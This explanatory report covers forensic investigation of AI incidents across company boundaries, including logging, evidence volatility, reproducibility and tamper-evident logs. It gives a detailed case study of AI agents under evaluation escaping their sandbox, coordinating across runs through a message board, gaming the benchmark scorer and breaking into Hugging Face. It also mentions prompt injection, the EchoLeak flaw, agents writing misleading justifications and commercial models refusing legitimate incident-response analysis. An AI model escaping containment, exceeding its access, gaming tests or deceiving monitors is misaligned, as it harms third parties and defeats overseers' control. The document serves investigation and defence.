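# Investigating AI Incidents Across Company Boundaries Without Disclosing Proprietary Models

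## Who holds which records after an AI incident

AI forensics is the investigation of an artificial intelligence system after it has caused harm, or after someone has used it to cause harm. Its methods come from digital forensics, the older discipline of recovering evidence from disks, phones and networks in a way that a court will accept. An investigator who seizes a disk has everything on it, but the records of an AI incident are usually split among several companies. One trains a language model and runs it on its own servers, a second builds a product on that model, and others supply the databases or payment services that the product calls. None of them can fully reconstruct an incident from its own records, and the company with the model will seldom hand over its code or its weights (the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour), because they are among its most valuable property.

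Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, gave a first working definition of AI forensics as the tools and procedures for gathering, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI systems. They sorted that evidence by whether a fault might lie in the training, the underlying hardware and software, the surrounding application or the model itself. They also complained that AI safety researchers and forensic examiners were not working together. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave, object that a definition based on failure excludes cases where a criminal used a system that worked perfectly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, add that the scheme predates today's large language models and offers little guidance on the document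 stores and action records that matter in current cases.

Auditing and monitoring produce documents that look similar to those from forensics. Auditors examine a system before release and ask how it might fail. Monitoring takes place while the system is in use, to detect trouble and keep enough context to understand it. Forensics starts after the event, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun add the conditions that its findings must survive a challenge from an opponent and that the investigator usually lacks part of the system. Forensics uses much of the same raw material as monitoring, but engineers keep their logs to run a service and may delete them when they no longer need them for that purpose. Evidence needs a chain of custody, which is a documented account of who held it and what they did with it.

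### Incidents, parties and three questions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares this definition with others and finds that the main disagreement is over near misses. The public AI Incident Database accepts near misses, while the European Union's AI Act excludes them from its definition of a "serious incident". California's law SB 53 covers some events before any harm occurs, such as a model deceiving its own developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk. The choice of definition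 determines what a company must report, but it matters much less for reconstructing an event, because a near miss leaves the same kinds of records as a disaster.

Public catalogues of incidents give little idea of how often harm occurs. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 disclosed events involving agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as browsers, databases and payment services. In 336 of the records, the system that acted was built on generative AI, and 81 of those (24 per cent) involved actual harm. That share describes the collection and does not measure the risk of using an agent, because the records include researchers' demonstrations and disclosures, almost all of which describe something that could happen.

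The provider is the company that develops a model and usually runs it for others. The deployer is the organisation that uses a provider's model in its own product or work. A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf a system acts and whom others can hold to account. A trust domain is the set of systems and records that one organisation controls and outsiders cannot check for themselves. In *HANSARD*, a proposed architecture for recording what agents do, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) expect the evidence in a realistic case to lie in four trust domains, those of the provider, the deployer, the maker of a tool and the maker of the orchestration software that passes messages between model and tools. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, left traces in several companies' records. Staeves and colleagues note that where a record is held also determines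 which country's law applies to a request for it.

An investigation must establish what happened, what caused it, and who is answerable. Sardianos and colleagues complain that current practice conflates these questions. Each needs its own standard of evidence. For a disputed transfer, a complete list of payments establishes what happened but not the cause, because the list is the same whether the cause was a defective model or a forged document. Knowing the cause still does not establish who is answerable, which depends on who could have foreseen the harm and who could have prevented it.

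### One incident, three investigators

Dehghantanha and Homayoun use one hypothetical case throughout their paper. A regulated financial advice firm deploys an assistant built on another company's model. The assistant uses a system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every request), a retrieval store (documents that the software searches for relevant passages), the customers' past conversations, and a tool that executes transactions subject to policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. Someone may have caused this by poisoning the data used for fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a model to a task), corrupting an entry in the retrieval store, or planting instructions in a text that the assistant read (prompt injection). Other possible causes are an update to the model by the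 provider or an existing weakness in how transactions are authorised.

The firm can collect the request and response logs, the prompts, the customer histories, the retrieval store in its current state, the tool call records and the policy check results, but it cannot collect the model. Companies that build on someone else's model usually have this kind of grey-box access, in which the investigator holds the deployment records but none of the model's internals.

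The provider has white-box access. It holds the weights, saved intermediate versions, training configuration, and training and fine-tuning data. In the paper's scheme, a white-box investigator also has all the other records, which is more than most providers hold. A provider that sees only the requests reaching its servers would have to ask the firm for the policy-check results. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that real access is often incomplete, and they define the three regimes by what an investigator can obtain in a given case, regardless of the investigator's job.

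A regulator called in after the incident starts with black-box access, so it sees only inputs and outputs, including the harmful advice that clients reported. It can get anything more only from the firm or the provider. The defrauded clients have their own chats and account statements, and they also depend on the firm or the provider for anything else.

The three reach different conclusions from these positions. The provider traces the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples, a finding the paper grades as high confidence. The firm shows that the suspicious retrieval entry does not reproduce the behaviour on its own and that the policy checks ran as configured, and this finding has medium confidence. The regulator builds a substitute model and shows that the harmful behaviour was systematic, but its confidence is low, and it cannot tell whether the cause lay in the model or in its inputs.

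The grades are stipulated, since nobody ran this case, and they measure only access and don't account for motive. The party that can best see the training data is also to blame if that data was bad, and Sardianos and colleagues base their whole design on the premise that the suspects produce the record. The firm's checks also ran as configured and let an unauthorised transaction through, so someone at the firm has to explain the configuration, however bad the provider's data was.

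What should the firm and the provider have kept? Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, name three kinds of information:

- Activity logs, covering the inputs and outputs of every component, the filters and parsing code as well as the model, with timestamps and identifiers.
- System documentation and access, including the exact model version, the settings in force and a log of changes.
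- Tool information: which tools the agent had, in what version, with what permissions, and what state they were in before and after it used them.

One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a malicious email could extract confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. The public advisories show that the filters let the hidden instructions through, but not whether the model mistook those instructions for the user's or recognised them as foreign and complied anyway. These two faults need different repairs.

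A deployer may hold more records than it realises. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on a virtual machine, had it perform a series of actions, and compared disk copies taken before and after each one. Nearly everything of interest was in one hidden folder. The most informative item was the session transcript, which contained the conversation, the tool calls and the model's written reasoning. The study covers only one version of one program on Linux, but it shows how much grey-box access can reveal. Gruber and Hilgert consider the central difficulty to be separating what the agent did from what the user had "requested, knew, or intended".

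According to *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), an investigator of a disputed payment may need to establish what the agent submitted, where the destination account had previously appeared, and which record the agent cited for it. The firm therefore needs to preserve both the text of the records and the identifiers that tie each citation to a specific record in that run. Without them, an investigator might guess the right link but would have no evidence for it.

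### What disappears first

Forensic examiners first collect the evidence that will disappear soonest. RFC 3227, the standard guidance for ordinary computers, starts with the processor and memory and ends with archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent order for AI systems, with nine layers ranked from most to least volatile.

| Layer | Contents | Prospects of recovery |
|---|---|---|
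| 1. Accelerator memory | Intermediate results on the graphics processor | Very poor with present tools; usually needs instruments installed before the incident |
| 2. Assembled context window | The full text put to the model for one request: instructions, message, retrieved passages | Good if the serving software logged it; otherwise it usually vanishes with the request |
| 3. Traffic in transit | Requests, responses and tool calls on the network | Only if capture was running at the time |
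| 4. Host memory | State of the serving and orchestration software | Possible in principle; few tools can interpret it |
| 5. Serving logs | Requests, responses, routing decisions | Usually good, provided that logging was on |
| 6. Retrieval store | Documents and their search index | Good, but only as a copy of one moment |
| 7. Agent traces and memory | Saved actions and accumulated notes | Depends on the orchestration software |
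| 8. Weights and checkpoints | The trained model and its saved versions | Easy for the holder, closed to everyone else |
| 9. Training data and lineage | The data and process that produced the model | Most stable, and usually with the original developer alone |

In the invented case, the firm notices the fraud after some weeks. By then the first four layers are gone, unless the firm arranged in advance to capture them. The last two are intact on the provider's premises. The firm has only the layers in between, but the explanation, poisoned fine-tuning data, is in layer nine. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this the volatility reachability inversion, in which the evidence that lasts longest, and is often the most probative, is the hardest to reach for the party the incident affects first.

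The ranking is a proposal from researchers who say they have not tested their procedure on a body of real investigations. Contracts can also change the order. Ezell and colleagues found in May 2025 that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. Under such an agreement, the provider's copy of layer five is about as perishable as layer two. The law now sets a minimum retention period for some systems' logs.

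Staeves and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice about where to look. They matched each kind of trace with the questions it might help answer, then assessed whether established techniques could answer them. Those techniques were mostly adequate for company policies, audit results, version histories and deployment records. But no reliable forensic method exists for inferring a purpose or a cause from a model's weights, so the model is often best left as "a last resort". They tested their catalogue of traces on the United States inquiry into the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Of the 30 relevant items in the public file, 26 were governance and quality records, such as training rules, fatigue policy and braking procedures, and four were data from the drive itself. But Uber had both developed the automated driving system and run the test drives, so the inquiry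 never had to cross the boundary between provider and deployer.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Staeves and colleagues classify existing techniques as sufficient to establish which actions an AI system performed and to determine accountability from a company's documents, but they say that linking those actions to the input that prompted them needs techniques that do not yet exist. The inversion therefore mainly hinders work on the second of the three questions, the one about cause. Even there, white-box access is less useful than its name suggests, because Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe methods for tracing behaviour to training data as approximate, sensitive to assumptions and hard for others to reproduce. The firm's modest records can still narrow the possible causes, as its test of the retrieval entry did. Staeves and colleagues add that usage and billing logs may be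 the only evidence available when investigators cannot access the model itself.

### Hashes and signatures

Once a party has collected a record, it must be able to show later that nobody altered it. The basic tool is the cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always yields the same value, changing one letter yields an unrelated value, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same value. If the firm gives the regulator the hash of its tool-call log on Monday and the log itself a year later, the regulator can recompute the hash and check that the two match. In the meantime, the hash of a long and varied log reveals practically nothing about its contents. A short record, such as an account number, is less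 safe because an outsider can hash every plausible number until one matches.

A digital signature identifies who signed a record, which a hash alone cannot do. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*)), where *H*(*m*) is the hash of the record *m*. Anyone with the matching public key can check *s* against *m*, and the check succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that record. In the invented case, the provider hashes and signs the weights and the fine-tuning data, while the firm freezes its retrieval store and exports its traces with hashes and timestamps. The regulator can preserve transcripts and whatever version number the service reported.

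Hashes and signatures protect a record only after it is hashed. They don't reveal whether the log was already false or whether an entry was never recorded.

### Why the same input may give a different answer

An examiner who doubts a finding about a disk can repeat the analysis on a copy and expect the same result, but repeating an analysis of a language model may give a different result because of factors that different companies control.

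The first reason is deliberate chance. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

*T* is a setting called temperature. The software draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. With scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019, so the software picks something other than the most likely token in more than a third of runs. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the most likely token's probability to 0.869, and raising the temperature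 to 2 reduces it to 0.453. Each token becomes part of the input for the next and may trigger a tool call, so one unlikely draw can lead the agent to take a completely different series of actions.

This matters when an investigator tries to reproduce a harmful act and fails. If someone sent the toy agent the same message fifty times, the chance that it would never deny the request is 0.981⁵⁰, or about 38 per cent. Repeated failure to reproduce an act is therefore weak evidence that the agent did not do what the client alleges.

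A starting number, the seed, completely determines the generator's random draws. With the same seed, model, input, settings and numerical conditions, the output repeats. At a temperature of zero, the software normally takes the top-scoring token and needs no draw. Zero temperature and a fixed seed are still not enough for reproducible results, though *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes a common assumption that they are. Computers round numbers, so on an ordinary machine (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A model performs enormous numbers of such additions, and when two tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can change which one the software picks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), which tested models under 12 runtime configurations, notes that the hardware factors involved are often beyond the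 user's control.

The order of the additions depends partly on other customers' requests, because servers process many requests together in batches. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced most of the variation at temperature zero to the changing size of those batches. The company also showed how to remove this variation, though doing so slows processing somewhat, and the paper describes exact reproduction as a tractable engineering problem. Only whoever runs the servers can apply the fix, and for the financial firm that is the provider.

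Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed also cannot preserve data outside the model, such as a web page or a database row. If the firm's retrieval store has changed since the incident, the model receives a different input even when the client's question is identical. The firm can guard against this by saving the assembled context and the tools' responses.

A silent update, in which a provider replaces or retires a model without telling its users, can leave a regulator unable to test the model involved in an incident. If the regulator preserves its transcripts and the reported version number but then learns that the provider has already changed the model, any new test will run on the successor. Without model version attestation, a verifiable link between an output and the exact model and configuration that produced it, the regulator must rely on the provider's account of how similar the two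 models are.

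## The Hugging Face intrusion: one event in several companies' records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own servers broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI later described their route in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet connection, and switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do. The agents got out through a flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog program that supplied the sandbox with software packages. They then took over an application that a customer of the cloud service Modal had left open to the internet, and attacked Hugging Face from there.

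OpenAI was both the provider and the deployer of the models, as Uber was in the inquiry into its test car. But this time the harmed party was another company with its own logs. JFrog, Modal, Modal's unidentified customer, and a storage service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1" also held evidence.

### What each company knew, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through a group of related alerts in its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company cut off the agents' access on July 13 and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. There the company attributed the attack to an autonomous agent framework, apparently built on a tool for security research, and said it did not know which language model the framework used. It considered two possibilities, both of which were wrong: a commercial model whose safeguards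 someone had defeated, or an unrestricted open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Hugging Face had also reported the incident to law enforcement.

OpenAI had relevant evidence well before that date. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an Artifactory outage, and the next day responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, reported a flaw to JFrog on July 6 and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, agents reached the internet again. OpenAI concedes that some of these early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

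On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to July 16, based on an August talk by OpenAI.) On July 19 an alert about unusual account activity around Artifactory led OpenAI to another ExploitGym run. Nobody at the company yet connected the run with Hugging Face, but investigating it led OpenAI to discover its own part in the intrusion. The agents' attacks on OpenAI's infrastructure had set off the alert, and by OpenAI's later account those attacks were not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

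OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on July 20. OpenAI's responders had preserved files from an account at Organization 1 that the agents had used for storage, and the files included Hugging Face credentials. The responders contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. It had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The credentials alone were weak evidence that the incidents were connected, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where others could have found them too. The storage account and the server name were much harder to explain as coincidence, and Hugging Face had found both without OpenAI's help.

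Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 "without knowing who was responsible", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on July 21 in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, which named GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased, more capable model among those responsible. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on July 27. Two OpenAI employees presented their reconstruction at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, and the company published its written report on August 26.

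The press reported that OpenAI failed to notice its agents' behaviour until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat. OpenAI replied that the reporting contained inaccuracies but did not identify them. OpenAI's own dates support the main claim, since the alert of July 19 came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out and three days after the disclosure that mentioned law enforcement.

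### How Hugging Face recovered the agents' actions

The July 27 timeline covers about 17,600 actions, which Hugging Face grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the company's summary. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13.

Most of this did not come from Hugging Face's own logs. While the company was working to stop the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the application on Modal. It matched the entries to commands and to submissions in the evaluation, then compared them with its own records from the machines that process datasets, from its public interface and from the affected containers. The daily figures, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* sets out, indicate how much depended on the outside source:

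| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up control |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's clusters and network |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Taking data out, keeping access, cleaning up |

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11. Of the 17,613 actions, 4,914 (28 per cent) took place in the first two days, when Hugging Face's internal systems had little to record. Without Modal's logs, Hugging Face's account would have begun with the agents' entry into its own systems.

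Hugging Face recovered only some of those logs, so the total is a minimum. The logs also came from a machine on which the agents had full administrative control, so the agents could have altered or deleted them. Hugging Face's platform logs provide a check on the entries from July 11 onwards, but the best check on earlier entries is in OpenAI's records.

The agents had encrypted much of what they sent, and nobody could read thousands of entries quickly by hand. Hugging Face therefore used language models, starting with commercial ones. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code in bulk, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The July 16 disclosure did not name the models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that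 the later timeline identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The model deciphered most of the encrypted material, and its analysis helped build the timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours, while such work usually takes days. The distinction between damage and decoys is less certain than the count of actions because it depends on the model's judgement as well as the logs.

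Working this way also kept the attackers' data, including live credentials, inside Hugging Face's own trust domain. Hugging Face did not yet know that the operator behind the attack was OpenAI, one of the main sellers of commercial models. If it had used OpenAI's service for the analysis, it would have sent its evidence to the party it was trying to identify.

### The accounts side by side

| Party | Records it held | What it could show alone | What it needed from others |
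|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Platform logs, and agents' logs retrieved from Modal | What the agents reached and copied, and whether altered software went out to users | Who ran the agents, which models they used, how many there were and how they got out |
| OpenAI | The agents' transcripts and written reasoning, their messages, and Artifactory's storage | Which model took which step, and by what route it left the sandbox | Confirmation that its agents' activity was the breach Hugging Face had disclosed, and the full effect there |
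| JFrog | Artifactory's code and the reports of its flaws | That the flaws existed and that new versions fixed them | Whether anyone had used them, and when |
| Modal | Records of its own platform | That the platform's isolation held and that a customer's application had been open to anyone | Whose agents had come through it |

The two main accounts agree on the order of events. Agents took over the application on Modal on July 9, got into Hugging Face's dataset-processing machines on July 11, and went from one machine to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The accounts are not independent, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline and published its own report a month later, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. The matches of July 20 are stronger evidence, because each company had made its finding before the two shared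 them.

The accounts of the damage complement each other. OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which compares successive versions of the public accounts, adds figures from Hugging Face's side. Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations against its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still opened one object containing 136 keys. They also read one internal database and five customer datasets whose names suggested a link to the benchmark. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it released. The same article warns against reading too much into such negative findings, since the absence of bulk extraction from the reviewed logs does not prove that no data left.

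JFrog had the least information because the agents attacked an Artifactory installation that OpenAI ran on its own servers. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), first published on July 27, mentions several zero-days (flaws previously unknown to the maker) that OpenAI had reported to JFrog. OpenAI's first statement had mentioned only one zero-day in the proxy. *Before the Hugging Face Breach* pointed out this difference and noted that neither company had confirmed whether the flaws in the public vulnerability catalogue were the ones the agents had used. The August report partly resolves the difference, because it describes agents exploiting different Artifactory flaws at different times. However, it gives a catalogue number for only one of them, and that number is not among the nine that noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (2026) lists from the July fixes.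 Outsiders therefore still cannot match each step of the escape to a published flaw.

JFrog also claims that OpenAI was running "a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event", but doesn't say which event. By OpenAI's dates, it rebuilt Artifactory within two days of the July 4 outage, but it did so by removing shared credentials and blocking vulnerable paths. Agents got out again on July 8 through another flaw, and JFrog released public fixes on July 27. The claim may be true of one flaw, but it doesn't describe the whole sequence.

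### The customer on Modal

Hugging Face's timeline did not name the company that hosted the agents' base. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026) identified it as Modal Labs, citing a Modal executive and two other sources. In a longer version of the story, Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, says that the agent exploited vulnerable code written by a customer, and that Modal's platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way". Hugging Face then edited its timeline to clear Modal. OpenAI declined to discuss the customer specifically.

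Early reports of this event differed. *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (Claims Journal, 2026) described access to a customer account, while OpenAI said in its July 28 update that its models had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four services. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Modal was one of the four services. But according to the August report, agents had full control inside the customer's container after the exploitation of a publicly reachable application, and Modal's own platform was not compromised. It remains unclear how this fits with the earlier count of four accounts.

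The public record also doesn't settle how open the application was. Modal says the customer had published an endpoint that let anyone on the internet run code. OpenAI agrees that the application required no authentication, but its table of events shows agents sharing a key for it, which Willison describes as weak. The difference matters for judging how much the customer is to blame, because requiring no key is worse than using a weak one. Hugging Face corrected its text again on July 30 to say that an unknown third party had set up the application and that the maintainers of ExploitGym were not involved. The public has no statement from that third party or from Organization 1, only other companies' descriptions of what happened on their accounts.

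### From one agent to about 700

Hugging Face's first disclosure described a "swarm of short-lived sandboxes" and gave no number of agents. Its fuller timeline was less accurate on this point because it described a single agent from a single run, as noze observed. At Black Hat, OpenAI's speakers revealed that agents in separate runs had been exchanging messages through Artifactory, which neither company had mentioned in writing.

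On August 26, three outside researchers whom OpenAI had let examine its records reported counting roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which went on to take part in the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Hugging Face probably could not have found this out from its own evidence. The agents shared stolen credentials, worked through a common base and used common channels for commands and results. To Hugging Face, hundreds of agents working this way would look much like one very busy agent. The messages in which they divided up the work were on OpenAI's servers, so Hugging Face still cannot confirm the figure of 700. Dividing the 17,600 actions by 700 to get about 25 each does not help either, because the two numbers come from different records and the record of actions is incomplete.

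The change from one agent to hundreds also changes the explanation. A single agent breaking out of its sandbox points to a weakness in that sandbox, but hundreds of agents cooperating across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart also point to a failure in the separation between runs. An internal OpenAI team noticed signs of this second failure in message-board activity around May 26, a month before the June 27 responders did, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the activity's significance in early July.

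### What the joined accounts leave open

Some contradictions disappeared once OpenAI published a dated table of events. After Black Hat, noze had found that two press reports of the same talk disagreed about when the agents took over Artifactory. One gave June 26 and the other July 4 to 6. According to the August report, the agents obtained administrator rights on June 26 and OpenAI discovered this on July 5, so the two press reports had apparently dated different events. Hugging Face also corrected the length of the intrusion, which was about four and a half days for the whole campaign and two and a half inside its own systems. Citations of its timeline are therefore ambiguous unless they specify the version.

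The start of the campaign is harder to reconcile. Hugging Face puts the first command run with full control of the outside application at 04:01 on July 9. OpenAI puts the first code its agents ran there at 08:30 and the first confirmed full control at 11:34. The first entry for an activity in an incomplete log may be later than the actual start but not earlier, so 04:01 is the better estimate if the clocks agreed. OpenAI's table indirectly supports the earlier time, since it shows agents already sharing instructions for taking over the application at 03:32.

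The list of models changed too. The July 21 statement said that the combination of models "included" two, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune that the company had mentioned two of them. The August report attributes the Hugging Face intrusion to exactly two models, mainly an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It links a third to the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Hugging Face could not have checked which models were involved, because an action leaves the same trace whichever model took it.

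The agents' motive for the attack is still disputed. Hugging Face believed they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI's report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Hugging Face had inferred a motive from what the agents took, and on July 30 it softened its wording, replacing a reference to answer keys with one to an apparent connection with the benchmark. The agents' reasoning is more direct evidence, but two readings of material from the same company have still led to different conclusions.

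### What no party could have established alone

Hugging Face could have documented most of the damage by itself, but it could not have established who caused it. By July 20 its findings included the name of an OpenAI server, which was equally consistent with an innocent explanation. The attackers had already passed through a stranger's machine on Modal, and they could have used OpenAI's server the same way. OpenAI had even contacted Hugging Face three days earlier as a possible victim itself. Evidence inside OpenAI ruled this out, because the stolen credentials turned up in files tied to a test that OpenAI was running.

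OpenAI was better placed because its transcripts covered much of the attack, and a thorough reading might have revealed the intrusion without any help. But a week passed between the end of the attack and the call of July 20, and a set of leaked credentials became evidence of a break-in only with Hugging Face's answer. Even with a perfect reading of the transcripts, OpenAI would not have known what Hugging Face's staff had blocked or repaired, or whether any altered software had reached users.

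Reconstructing the full path from the test environment to Hugging Face's clusters required records from both companies and from the machine on Modal between them. JFrog confirmed that the flaws were real, which supports the first step of that path. The companies combined these records voluntarily, in a process that began with a request to replace some credentials. Hugging Face can check the parts of OpenAI's account that concern Hugging Face's own systems or the logs retrieved from Modal. It has to rely on records that OpenAI kept and selected for what happened inside OpenAI's research environment from May onwards, and outside researchers have examined only some of those records.

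## Proving that a log is unaltered and complete

Hugging Face cannot independently verify that OpenAI's transcripts of the July intrusion are unaltered and complete. The same problem arises in most AI incidents, because the records come from companies with an interest in what the investigation finds. Sardianos and colleagues describe three adversaries an investigator may face. An outside attacker can steer an agent by prompt injection without altering the logs. An agent that expects an investigation can write innocent-sounding reasons for its actions. Whoever runs the logging system can omit, reorder or invent entries.

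It is much easier to prove that nobody changed an entry than to prove that nobody left one out.

### Hash chains

A single hash fixes a finished file, but a log keeps growing. A hash chain extends the protection by making each entry's hash cover the previous hash as well:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is entry *i*, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The latest value, called the head of the chain, depends on every entry so far. Changing entry 3 of 1,000 changes *h*₃ and every value after it. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), the method originates with Haber and Stornetta, who linked hashes this way to timestamp documents.

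A chain proves little if one company controls both the log and the head, because that company can rewrite entries and recompute all the later hashes. In its current release, the *BioFirewall* (2026) screening system for AI-assisted genome design has this weakness. Deleting the latest entries is even simpler, because the first 900 entries of a valid chain of 1,000 are also a valid chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, reports a short test of its own log. The check detected altered timestamps, tool names and signatures, but it missed entries deleted from the end because nothing recorded the chain's expected length.

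An outsider who holds the head and the number of entries can detect both kinds of tampering. The head serves as a commitment, a short published value that fixes a record's content without revealing it.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes how to protect a log on a machine that an intruder may later take over. When logging begins, the machine shares a secret key with a trusted computer elsewhere. It uses the key to compute an authentication code for each entry, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. Because the hash cannot be reversed, an intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501 and cannot forge earlier entries. The trusted computer can derive every key from the starting key and check the whole log. The intruder can delete entries, but the trusted computer will detect the deletion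 the next time it receives the log. The design in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) also detects forged or missing entries on a compromised machine, and it lets an auditor identify the unaltered entries from before the tampering.

Neither method makes entries from after the break-in trustworthy, since the intruder then controls what the machine writes. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a later email in which Kelsey says such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". On the Modal machine that the agents took over on July 9, the method would have protected only entries from before the takeover, but Hugging Face needed the later ones.

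Schneier and Kelsey also describe machines that regularly write each other's latest hash into their own logs. A provider and a deployer could do the same. Neither could then rewrite its earlier entries without contradicting the other's log.

### Merkle trees and published roots

In a dispute between companies, the logger may be under suspicion. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) therefore assumes an untrusted logger and auditors who can demand proofs from it at any time. The design uses a Merkle tree, which arranges hashes in layers.

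Take a log of eight entries. The software hashes each entry to get *h*₁ to *h*₈. It then hashes these in pairs, so that *h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), and combines the results in pairs again until only one value remains:

*R* = *H*(*h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *h*₅₆₇₈)

This value, called the root, depends on every entry, as the head of a chain does. The logger signs the root and publishes it as a commitment.

Suppose an auditor who has the root wants to check whether entry 3 is in the log. The logger sends the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes, *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈. The auditor hashes the entry to get *h*₃, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, combines that with *h*₁₂, and combines the result with *h*₅₆₇₈. If the final value equals the published root, entry 3 was in the log when the logger published that root. The three hashes reveal practically nothing about the other seven entries,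 as long as nobody can guess what those entries contain.

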